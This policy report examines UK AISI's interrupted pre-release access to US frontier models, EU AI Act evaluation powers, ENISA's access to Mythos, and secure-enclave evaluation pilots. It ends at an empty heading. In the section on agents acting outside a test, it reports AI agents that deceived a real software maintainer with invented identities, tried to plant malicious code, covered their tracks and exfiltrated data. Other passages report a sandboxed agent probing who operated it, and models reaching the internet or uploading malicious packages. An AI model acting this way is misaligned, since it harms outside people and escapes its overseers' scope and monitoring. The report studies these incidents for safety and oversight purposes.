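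Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's statement that this was the first time a major model had launched without AISI receiving it beforehand. That statement can only refer to models from the leading American developers, since AISI published its first standalone assessment of a Chinese model in July. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist.

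The Cabinet Office didn't dispute the report. A spokesperson told ITPro that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, also reports AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how easily it can be monitored. OpenAI therefore gave AISI early access during the same few weeks in which Anthropic did not.

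A possible explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Once a model is on general sale, AISI can test it as an ordinary customer but still needs the developer's help to switch off the safeguards.

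A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. The official also said that the developers are American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

That can't have been true for long. The two governments' institutes tested models together in 2024, and both governments were testing Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch in June 2026. It more likely began in early August, when the administration finalised its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Outsiders can't check whether the secret framework includes an instruction for developers to make allies wait. Even after August,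 the policy allowed AISI to test GPT-6 Astra before launch. Perhaps the American review had already finished, or officials had not yet made the request.

### The reversal

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that developers could again share unreleased models with AISI. According to Butcher, the decision covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), attributes the news to The Telegraph and adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded.

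The evidence for each part of the story varies a lot:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | The Cabinet Office, on the record, and OpenAI's system card |
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | The Financial Times; AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access |
| The White House asked developers to wait | Unnamed sources in Politico, including an American official; an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
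| The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director | Politico's unnamed sources |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Politico's inference; Anthropic has not explained its decision |
| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph |

The request is fairly well established, since officials of both governments described it, although none gave their name. Anthropic's motive is less certain. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to add domestic and international partners. The company may have been complying with a request from Washington, or it may have acted unasked, out of caution after the June order.

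Accounts also differ on how strong the request was. Politico used the word "asked", whereas Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing. No published document supports "ordered", though the difference matters less after the June order.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph articles, so it measures how long the public knew about the restriction. If the same policy kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the restriction had lasted at least 40 days by 11 October. The accounts of the reversal concern unreleased models and leave unclear whether AISI then received Mythos 5.1, which was already out.

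### The models released in November

AISI did test at least one major November release, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November. The institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December. It had run the model on Zero Energy, a new cyber range with specialist-reviewed security and no planted way in. Most cyber ranges contain a route for the model to find, so this test was more realistic.

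Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be alarming. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on cyber defence, responded by telling them to reassess their resilience immediately.

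AISI's summary doesn't state whether these tests took place before the launch. The safeguards were off, so OpenAI must have given the institute special access at some point. But the test took the model only about five hours, so AISI could have run it in the two weeks between the launch and its publication.

On 2 December AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which relies on "our pre-deployment testing". AISI evidently still regards early access as a normal part of its work. Neither publication shows whether Anthropic has resumed giving it that access. Anthropic's case would be more informative because it was the company that had held a model back.

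### What a delay costs

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the clearest example of what early access can achieve. According to CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the model's protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. CEPA probably overstates the danger when it writes that the flaws would have let users develop biological weapons, because users would still have needed a laboratory and the skill to use it. But finding the weaknesses before the public did was clearly useful.

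CEPA gives no dates for the GPT-5 work, so it doesn't show how much a few weeks matter. A later test by SecureBio, an American non-profit, does. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a full timeline, to which a 17-day wait can be added:

| Step | What happened | After a 17-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio receives the model | 26 October | 12 November |
| Preliminary findings go to OpenAI | 30 October | 16 November |
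| OpenAI supplies updated versions | 6 November | 23 November |
| Final report | 13 November | 30 November |
| Public release | 17 November | 17 November |

SecureBio found that one early version, with its external filters off, rarely refused a type of request it should have refused. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time. Under the wait, OpenAI would have had the preliminary findings one day before launch and the corrected version six days after it. The public would still have had some protection, because the versions with full safeguards refused the requests throughout. But the filters could have failed too, which is why the model's own refusals are needed as a second layer.

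Delaying testing is harmless if the developer also delays the launch, but it is a problem if the launch date stays fixed and the testers have to work one after another. If the US government had used the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, starting on 26 October, and AISI had been next in line, AISI would have received GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after everyone else.

The cost also depends on whether the American testers would have found the same flaws. Suppose a model has 20 weaknesses and each institute, working alone, has a 60% chance of finding any one of them. One institute would find 12 on average. If their chances are independent, both together would find

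20 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 16.8

so the second institute reduces the number of missed weaknesses from eight to about three. The real benefit is probably smaller, because testers with similar methods tend to miss the same things. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that evaluators in several countries, including the United States, already use AISI's Inspect software. But two governments also bring different specialists and secrets to a test, which would make their findings overlap less.

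### The agents that acted outside the test

In late July, agents in a routine cyber test at AISI attacked real people and organisations over the internet. The incident shows that a tester can cause harm even if it never leaks a model. The American side could have cited this as a better reason for caution than the developers' nationality, but it isn't among the reasons reported from Washington.

To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions in total outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

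The worst incident was on GitHub, where one agent tried to get an open-source project to accept malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

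The figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3%. These rates are not reliable estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. The conditions were also unusual, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the agent think it couldn't solve the task within the intended scope. The mistake doesn't entirely excuse the models, since some agents with correct instructions also went outside the test.

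AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. They didn't need to break out of its isolated environment, and they didn't do so. Nobody had told them not to deceive real people. AISI writes that such an instruction had not previously seemed necessary.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped the test within an hour. But the behaviour had started three days earlier, on 25 July. General network monitoring had caught it, and nothing was monitoring the agents themselves as they worked.

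The effects of a test can also cross a border. In this incident, a British institute's experiment reached strangers through an American platform, even though the weights probably never moved and no one had planned to use personal data. The transcripts now very likely contain some, because an agent had been looking into the lives of real software maintainers.

### The security a host must provide

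AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to make three changes before restarting them. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three with support from the NCSC and could resume most of its evaluation work. It called this the first phase.

The most important change is that AISI's staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, and finer controls limit what the agent can reach. But the Network's joint cyber exercise of 2025 suggested that cutting off the internet can lower a model's score. If AISI restricts access too much, it will protect people outside the test but underestimate what a real attacker could do with the same model.

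The second change is real-time monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope. The third is to design each test on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions. This includes checking that the model can solve the task by the intended route. The check matters for safety as well as accurate scores, because mistakes in AISI's task instructions contributed to the July incident.

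In April AISI had already reported on an agent it placed in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation it was in, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. A government that lends a secret test or an unreleased model to a foreign institute would want to know that this can't happen with its own material.

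When Politico reported the White House request, AISI had already paused its most dangerous cyber tests for its own reasons, so the request would have delayed those tests little before 1 October. Other testing had continued, including the work on GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September AISI published a finding that this model attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

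### Who should test first

There is a reasonable case for an American review first. A new model may find unrepaired flaws in government systems, and each additional organisation with access adds some risk of theft or an accident. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Trump administration rethought its hands-off approach to AI because the first Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws. A government that has just learned of such a threat will naturally want to protect its own networks before it shares a model that could be used to attack them.

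But AISI's nationality is weak evidence of how securely it works. Anthropic reportedly gave comparable American organisations access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's own review in September described four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests that should have been closed. If the concern is safety, Washington could set security conditions that any tester, British or American, must meet. It could also set a deadline for its own review so that allies have time to do theirs.

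Supporters of allied testing argue that the United States also benefits. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. CAISI's much smaller budget supports this. AISI gives its findings on an American model to an American company, which can fix the model for American users. In return, Britain gets early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that the institute's partnership with the US government was "very robust" and rested on the two countries' intelligence alliance, but the September request suggests that he was too optimistic.

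Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change expects AISI to lose its access. He called the Financial Times report "just the start of what is to come" and wrote that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years is "unserious". In his view, the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and a British-led network of institutes can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

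McBride wrote this before access was restored. That reversal and AISI's work on GPT-6.2 Astra both weaken his argument. But if The Telegraph is right, access was restored because a minister lobbied for it, and nothing in that account would stop another official from repeating the original request next year. His two-year limit is a guess, but Britain would be unwise to plan on permanent access.

### Proposals for firmer access or a different role

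Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on seeing models early. They suggest that it help build a British industry of independent AI testers, for example by setting requirements for firms that test systems used in critical infrastructure. They also want it to lead research on subjects such as verifying claims about AI systems and tracing what an agent has done. AISI could do all of this without permission from the US government. But its advice is valuable largely because its staff have worked with the newest models, and without that experience it might become just another research institute.

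An international agreement could bind governments as well as companies. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, but that did not prevent the request. A treaty would be harder to set aside, and the two countries already have one for nuclear secrets, which shows they can share very sensitive information when both see a military benefit. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards, a much looser commitment than a treaty. Common standards could make the two countries' tests easier to compare without giving either country the other's models. The standards would need the support of President Trump, who has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

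Britain could instead require testing by law. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. The British government has not gone that far. AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the reported reversal, that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. It hopes to shape voluntary practices that could later become formal standards. Narayan was preparing to say that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves, but the amendments he was reportedly planning deal with how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches.

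A statutory power would help most with models that companies want to sell in Britain, because Parliament could make testing a condition of sale. A developer might respond by launching later in Britain, and if the American government forbade it to share the model, it could not obey both governments. The power would have done little about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering that model only to American organisations and there were no British sales to put conditions on.

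## The European Union's power to evaluate models and its wait for Mythos

The European Union has something close to the legal power that campaigners want Britain to adopt. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order developers of general-purpose AI models to open them for testing, and to fine those that refuse. Britain's AISI has no such right, but it was assessing Anthropic's first Mythos model in April. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait until about September for a Mythos model. The Commission's power came too late to shorten most of that wait, and it may not have covered Mythos.

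### How the AI Act reaches developers abroad

The European Union's power to evaluate models comes from its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act. The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the market in the Union, wherever it is based. The same rule appears in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, which includes the amendments of July 2026.

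Placing a model on the market means making it available on the EU market for the first time. Under the Act, free supply counts if it is part of a commercial activity, and so does access through an API. If Anthropic sells API access to a firm in Munich, the Act covers the model even though its weights stay in Virginia. Coverage therefore depends on where the customers are. Under the CLOUD Act, it depends on which company controls the data, and under American export controls, it depends on who the user is and where they are.

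The Act classes the most capable models as having "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

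Some duties therefore begin before release. But Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A developer could make a good argument that this exclusion lets it refuse an evaluation of an unreleased model. AISI's voluntary arrangements are designed for such models.

### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, lets the AI Office evaluate a model on either of two grounds. The Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It may evaluate a model if the documents it has obtained aren't enough to determine whether the developer is obeying the Act. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, especially after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In both cases it must first consult a board of the member states'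 representatives.

Article 92 lets the Commission request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code is less useful than it sounds, because most of what a language model knows is in its weights, and the article doesn't mention those. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, is much more specific:

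| Access the Commission may request | What would cross the border | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| API | Test questions go out and answers come back | The developer could record the questions |
| Source code | The code, or testers who go to read it | It shows how the model runs but little of what it knows |
| Weights | A copy of the weights, or a remote login to them | Theft, and possibly American export law |
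| The machines that host the model | Testers who visit or log in | The same machines may hold customers' data |
| The model's internal state as it runs | Commands and measurements | Testers need specialist skills |

The list isn't exhaustive, and the Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, which goes well beyond an ordinary customer's account. The Commission can also set a deadline and a minimum speed, so a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for a large test.

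The developer must not impose constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A filter that blocks half of a set of hacking tasks would probably count as such a constraint, although the rules don't mention safeguards. AISI has to negotiate to have those filters removed.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could record its access, if this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. Most testers depend on a contract to stop a developer from keeping their questions. With logging off, the developer might not notice a stolen login, or an agent attacking outsiders as agents did during AISI's test in July, so the Commission's testers would need good monitoring of their own. In an API test the questions still pass through the developer's machines, so the Commission would also have to trust that the logging was off.

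### Who carries out the evaluation and who sees the evidence

The AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through public procurement. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management or staff with a developer, and any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

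A past contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. This is sensible because few organisations can test a frontier model well, and many of them learned how by working with developers. The developer under evaluation may object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

Experts must protect business secrets and maintain adequate security throughout their appointment. The Commission checks their security arrangements first and can dismiss experts whose arrangements fail. The rules don't say where a test must run. If the Commission asked for a copy of the weights, it would need somewhere in Europe secure enough to keep them.

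Test questions are harder to keep secret if an evaluation leads to a fine, because the developer then has a right to defend itself. The developer receives redacted versions of the documents that the Commission relies on. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see more if they promise not to share it, even with the developer. The Commission can withhold confidential material and, in exceptional cases, other documents. A developer can hardly dispute a failed test without knowing the questions, but a question is less useful for testing the next model once several outside experts have read it.

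### Fines and the 2026 amendments

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

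The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings. These powers are a strong threat to a company that wants European customers, but they achieve little against one that has decided not to sell a particular model in Europe.

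The evaluation power applied from 2 August 2026, but the detailed rules took effect only on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the package of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change or postpone Articles 92 and 101.

The amendments gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, when the same company makes both the product and the underlying model. The text on EUR-Lex lets the office order access to these systems, inspect a company's premises in the Union and impose penalties for each day of refusal. Article 101 mentions such periodic payments in passing but doesn't set an amount. The AI Office therefore has a clearer power to impose daily penalties on the maker of a chatbot than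 on the developer of the model inside it, although many large developers are both.

### Sending data from real-world tests outside the Union

Article 60 of the AI Act also governs how developers test high-risk AI systems on real people before the systems go on sale. These systems include software that sorts job applicants or decides which emergency patients to treat first. The developer needs approval from a national authority, but 30 days without a reply normally counts as approval. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six. A developer based outside the EU must have a legal representative there.

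Data from the test may go to a country outside the Union only with "appropriate and applicable safeguards under Union law", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 60*. For personal data, this points to the GDPR's transfer rules. A Boston company testing emergency-care software in a Lyon hospital could send patients' records home if it had joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework or signed the standard contractual clauses, and it could send the overall error rate without doing either.

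The condition covers all data from the test, not only personal data. This may not add much, because the condition requires only safeguards that already apply under other EU law. Its main effect is to make the test itself depend on lawful data transfers, so a company that sent records abroad carelessly could have its test stopped and also face a data protection fine.

The July amendments extended Article 60 to more kinds of product, including medical devices. They also added Article 60a, which lets member states set up their own schemes for testing AI in products such as cars and aircraft. Those schemes must include the same condition on data transfers. A carmaker that tested driving software in Spain under such a scheme could send footage to engineers in California if it had the right safeguards, whereas in China it would need the government's approval to export a large collection of footage.

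### ENISA's five-month wait

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos and gave access to a small group of companies and government bodies, most of them American. The model then found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. Some were in software that European banks and governments use. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states asked for access, because no European institution could see what the model had found.

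In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, asking for ENISA to get the model. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, citing short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU would make sure it received access "if needed" once the AI Office's powers began in August, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

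Accounts differ on when the negotiations started. The Next Web reports four or five meetings beginning shortly after the April announcement, followed by a trip to San Francisco by Commission officials in late May. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, citing Bloomberg, puts the start in late May, when Anthropic proposed to give ENISA access. Both could be right if the earlier meetings were about whether to share the model and the later ones were about how.

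Anthropic's offer to give ENISA access to Mythos became public around 1 June. The Next Web reported that the offer ended the standoff, but also quoted an ENISA spokesperson saying that "the conditions are still being agreed". A source told Pisonero Hernández that the priority was a framework for "secure access" (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The Commission and ENISA said only that they welcomed the prospect.

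The American export order of 12 June then cut off all foreign users. It lasted 18 of the roughly 100 days between the offer and the announcement that testing had begun, so it can't account for the whole delay. But when the order ended, only approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back. ENISA may have been waiting for the US government as well as Anthropic, though neither has explained the rest of the delay.

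On 10 September, five months after the first Mythos announcement, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. He credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He didn't say which day the tests started. ENISA did not receive the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September and had also withheld from AISI.

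### Where the tests ran and on what terms

ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, according to the one term that is public. It can presumably look for flaws in European software so that the owners can fix them. The restriction may rule out measuring how well the model attacks a network, as AISI does with simulated networks. If so, ENISA's work could make European systems safer but give the AI Office little evidence of how dangerous the model is.

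Neither side has said where the tests ran. ENISA was due to join Project Glasswing, whose members used the first Mythos model through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. ENISA probably used Mythos 5 the same way, in which case the weights stayed on an American company's machines. The Commission and its research service, the Joint Research Centre, are building a secure platform for testing advanced models, but it was not due until the end of 2026.

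If ENISA used the model through an API, the information at risk would belong mostly to the Europeans. To look for flaws in a government's software, ENISA would have to send the code to the model, whose answers would describe ways to break in. An American company would hold those answers, at least briefly, and they could be subject to American law. The Next Web suggested in June that data sovereignty, the sharing of findings with member states and the choice of systems to test were likely sticking points in the talks. That was a reasonable guess, but the two sides haven't published the terms that would confirm it.

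Cost was probably not the obstacle. Glasswing members paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for the first Mythos model. At those prices, a test with 400 attempts, each using five million input tokens, would cost about $50,000 plus the charge for output. It is unclear whether ENISA paid anything.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic switched off any safeguards for ENISA. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA is testing, so nobody could properly compare ENISA's scores with AISI's.

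The secure platform may matter as much as access to the model. The day before Regnier's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a badly configured test. Any institute that tests the model with an internet connection needs to be able to prevent such uploads.

### OpenAI's quicker offer

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and by 10 September ENISA had that model too. The Next Web contrasts this wait of about a week with the five months for Mythos.

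The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, which had never put Mythos on general sale. GPT-6 Astra was a public release, so ENISA could presumably have used it as an ordinary customer. The reports also don't say when ENISA received GPT-6 Astra, or whether ENISA's version had fewer safeguards than the public one.

GPT-5.6-Cyber, an earlier OpenAI model, may be a better comparison. ENISA already had it, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). Its name suggests a version made for security work, which would be more like Mythos. In May, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model with similar abilities. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, said the aim was to ensure that Europe's institutions and infrastructure were "properly defended". The offer also made OpenAI look helpful in a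 week when European politicians were criticising its main rival.

### Whether Article 92 could have forced Anthropic to share Mythos

Before 2 August the answer is no, because the power did not yet apply. After that date it depends on the model:

| Model | Availability | Could Article 92 cover it after 2 August? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Worldwide from 1 July | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Public release on 3 September | Yes, if OpenAI offered it in the EU |
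| Claude Mythos 5 | Approved partners only | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | American organisations only | Probably not |

Anthropic could have argued that it had never placed Mythos 5 on the Union market, because it chose each user and, from late June, the approved organisations were American. But a market doesn't have to be open to everyone. If a single company in the EU had paid for Mythos 5 before the June order, the Commission could have argued that Anthropic had placed the model on the market and that suspending access later didn't reverse this. Techzine lists NATO, which has its headquarters in Brussels, among Glasswing's roughly 200 members. The courts also haven't decided whether supplying a military alliance counts as supplying the Union market.

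ENISA's access might even have strengthened the Commission's case. If Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 to an EU agency commercially, the Commission could argue that the model was on the market. Anthropic could reply that the agency was only testing it, and that the Act excludes tests before a product reaches the market. A cautious developer might still hesitate to give a European agency early access if that could bring the whole model under the Commission's supervision.

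The Commission had a more promising option in Fable 5, which Anthropic was selling in Europe and which is essentially Mythos 5 with more safeguards. The AI Office could have demanded employee-level access to Fable 5 with its filters off. It would then have learned most of what it could learn from testing Mythos 5, without having to prove that Anthropic had placed Mythos itself on the market. Anthropic might have objected that removing the filters turned Fable 5 into a different product. That objection would be weak if the filters are separate programs, because Article 92 covers the model and not just the version that customers see.

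Even this route would have saved little time. The Commission could have used it only from 2 August, 39 days before it announced ENISA's access. It would also have had to consult the member states, write a reasoned request and give Anthropic time to comply.

The Next Web has both understated and overstated the AI Act's role. In June it wrote that the Act had no way to compel an American company to share its most powerful model with European regulators. That is wrong for models on the Union market but may be right for a model that a company keeps out of Europe. In September it presented ENISA's tests as one of the first examples of the Act being applied. It also cited Article 55 as the source of the power to examine models, but that article sets out developers' duties.

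ENISA is also separate from the AI Office. It advises on cybersecurity and helps member states respond to attacks, and Article 92 gives it no right to demand a model. The Commission could perhaps appoint people with ENISA's expertise to an evaluation, but the Commission's decision would set the terms, rather than an agreement with Anthropic. Nobody has said whether ENISA may pass its findings on Mythos 5 to the AI Office for use in enforcement.

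The American government could also obstruct a valid European request. If it issued another order like the one in June, a developer might have to choose between a European fine for refusing access and American penalties for granting it. The Commission must consider proportionality when it sets a fine, so it might be lenient with a company that the American government had forbidden to cooperate, but it still wouldn't have access to the model.

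### Whether the AI Office can use its power

In its account of what would change in August, the Commission says that "technical compliance dialogues" with developers would remain its first tool. The AI Office may use its formal powers, including evaluations, if these talks are not enough. Most of the relevant developers, including Anthropic, have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which describes how to assess and reduce systemic risks.

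Talks are a reasonable first step because they are quicker than a legal process, and a cooperative developer can explain its model better than an outsider could work it out. But in talks the AI Office learns mainly about tests the developer has already run. AISI found GPT-5's weaknesses by testing the model, and talks probably wouldn't have revealed flaws that OpenAI didn't know about.

The AI Office may also prefer talks because it has few people. It had a team of 36 when enforcement began, according to The Next Web. In April, according to LaCasse, Politico reported that officials inside the office thought it was understaffed and lacked the authority to deal with a major crisis. The July amendments require the EU to give the office "adequate resources" but leave the amount to the normal budget process. A recital, which explains the law but isn't binding by itself, calls for enough permanent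 staff with deep technical expertise.

Thirty-six people could probably supervise one outside evaluation but could hardly carry out several of their own. A serious cyber test requires people who can build a simulated network, run a model in it hundreds of times and read the logs. The office also has to hold dialogues with every large developer and now supervises many AI products. Outside experts could do much of the testing, but someone in the office would still have to choose the questions and judge the answers.

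The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, broadly welcomed the Commission's draft rules on evaluations. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, calls them meaningful clarifications and makes seven recommendations for improving them. The members of parliament who wrote to Virkkunen in May were more worried, and warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules weren't ready for AI hacking tools.

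Some European officials thought the fuss over Mythos was excessive. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told parliament in May that frontier AI was not "security's doomsday", and that companies were already using weaker models to repair their own software. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, said Europe also had to get the basics right. By one count, six of the 27 member states had still not written the EU's main cybersecurity directive into national law. They were right that ENISA could do a lot without Mythos, but the main reason for testing it was to learn what an attacker with a stronger model would soon be able to do, which weaker models can't show.

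The Commission presented ENISA's tests as the result of cooperation, not as a formal evaluation, so they don't show whether the AI Office can use Article 92. The rules don't require the Commission to announce when it requests access to a model, so a developer could receive a request, and even comply with it, before the public learned that an evaluation had begun.

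## Pilots that test a model without revealing it or the test data

Even the European Commission has to trust a developer not to record its test questions, and a developer that sends out its weights has to trust the tester. Several groups are trying to replace some of this trust with special hardware or mathematical proofs. The best-known effort comes from OpenMined, a non-profit whose free software, PySyft, lets two organisations run a computation together without showing each other their data.

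### How an enclave proves what it is running

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it. A secure enclave also protects data in use. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown. If the computer's owner opened the machine and copied that memory, they should get only scrambled data.

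Before sending secrets to a machine abroad, a tester needs evidence that it is a genuine enclave running the agreed software. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a process called attestation provides this evidence. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes at all. The chip then signs a report containing the hashes and a random number that the tester has just supplied, so nobody can reuse an old report. The tester checks the signature and the random number, and compares the hashes with the expected ones. If everything matches, the tester sends the data, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.

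Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the agreed software allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could change the code after the chip had signed the hashes. Both sides therefore need to inspect the software, or have someone they trust inspect it. They also need to be able to rebuild it from its source code and get the same hashes.

### The 2024 pilot with Anthropic and AISI

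In 2024 OpenMined tried this out with Anthropic and AISI. Neither brought anything secret. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an open model from 2019, in place of one of its own, and AISI supplied five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. The enclave was on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI models. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

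1. Anthropic and AISI each put their asset on a server of their own, along with a fake version in the same format.
2. A researcher used the fake versions to write the test code, then submitted it with rules about what could go in, what could come out and when the code could run.
3. Anthropic and AISI each reviewed and signed the code. They could also check the enclave's attestation through services run by Microsoft and Nvidia.
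4. The two servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections, and the enclave ran the test.
5. The enclave sent the result to the researcher who had started the test, deleted what was left and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest of the time writing and approving the test, even though it had only five rows of data and no one had secrets to protect. Approval for a valuable model would probably take much longer.

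The researcher could also see the model's full architecture (how its parts fit together). That didn't matter for GPT-2, but a frontier developer would want to hide its model's architecture. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 pilot did not protect either organisation's actual confidential assets. The pilot showed that a company and a government institute could follow the procedure together, but not that they would trust it with anything important.

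### The test of a Gemini model in 2026

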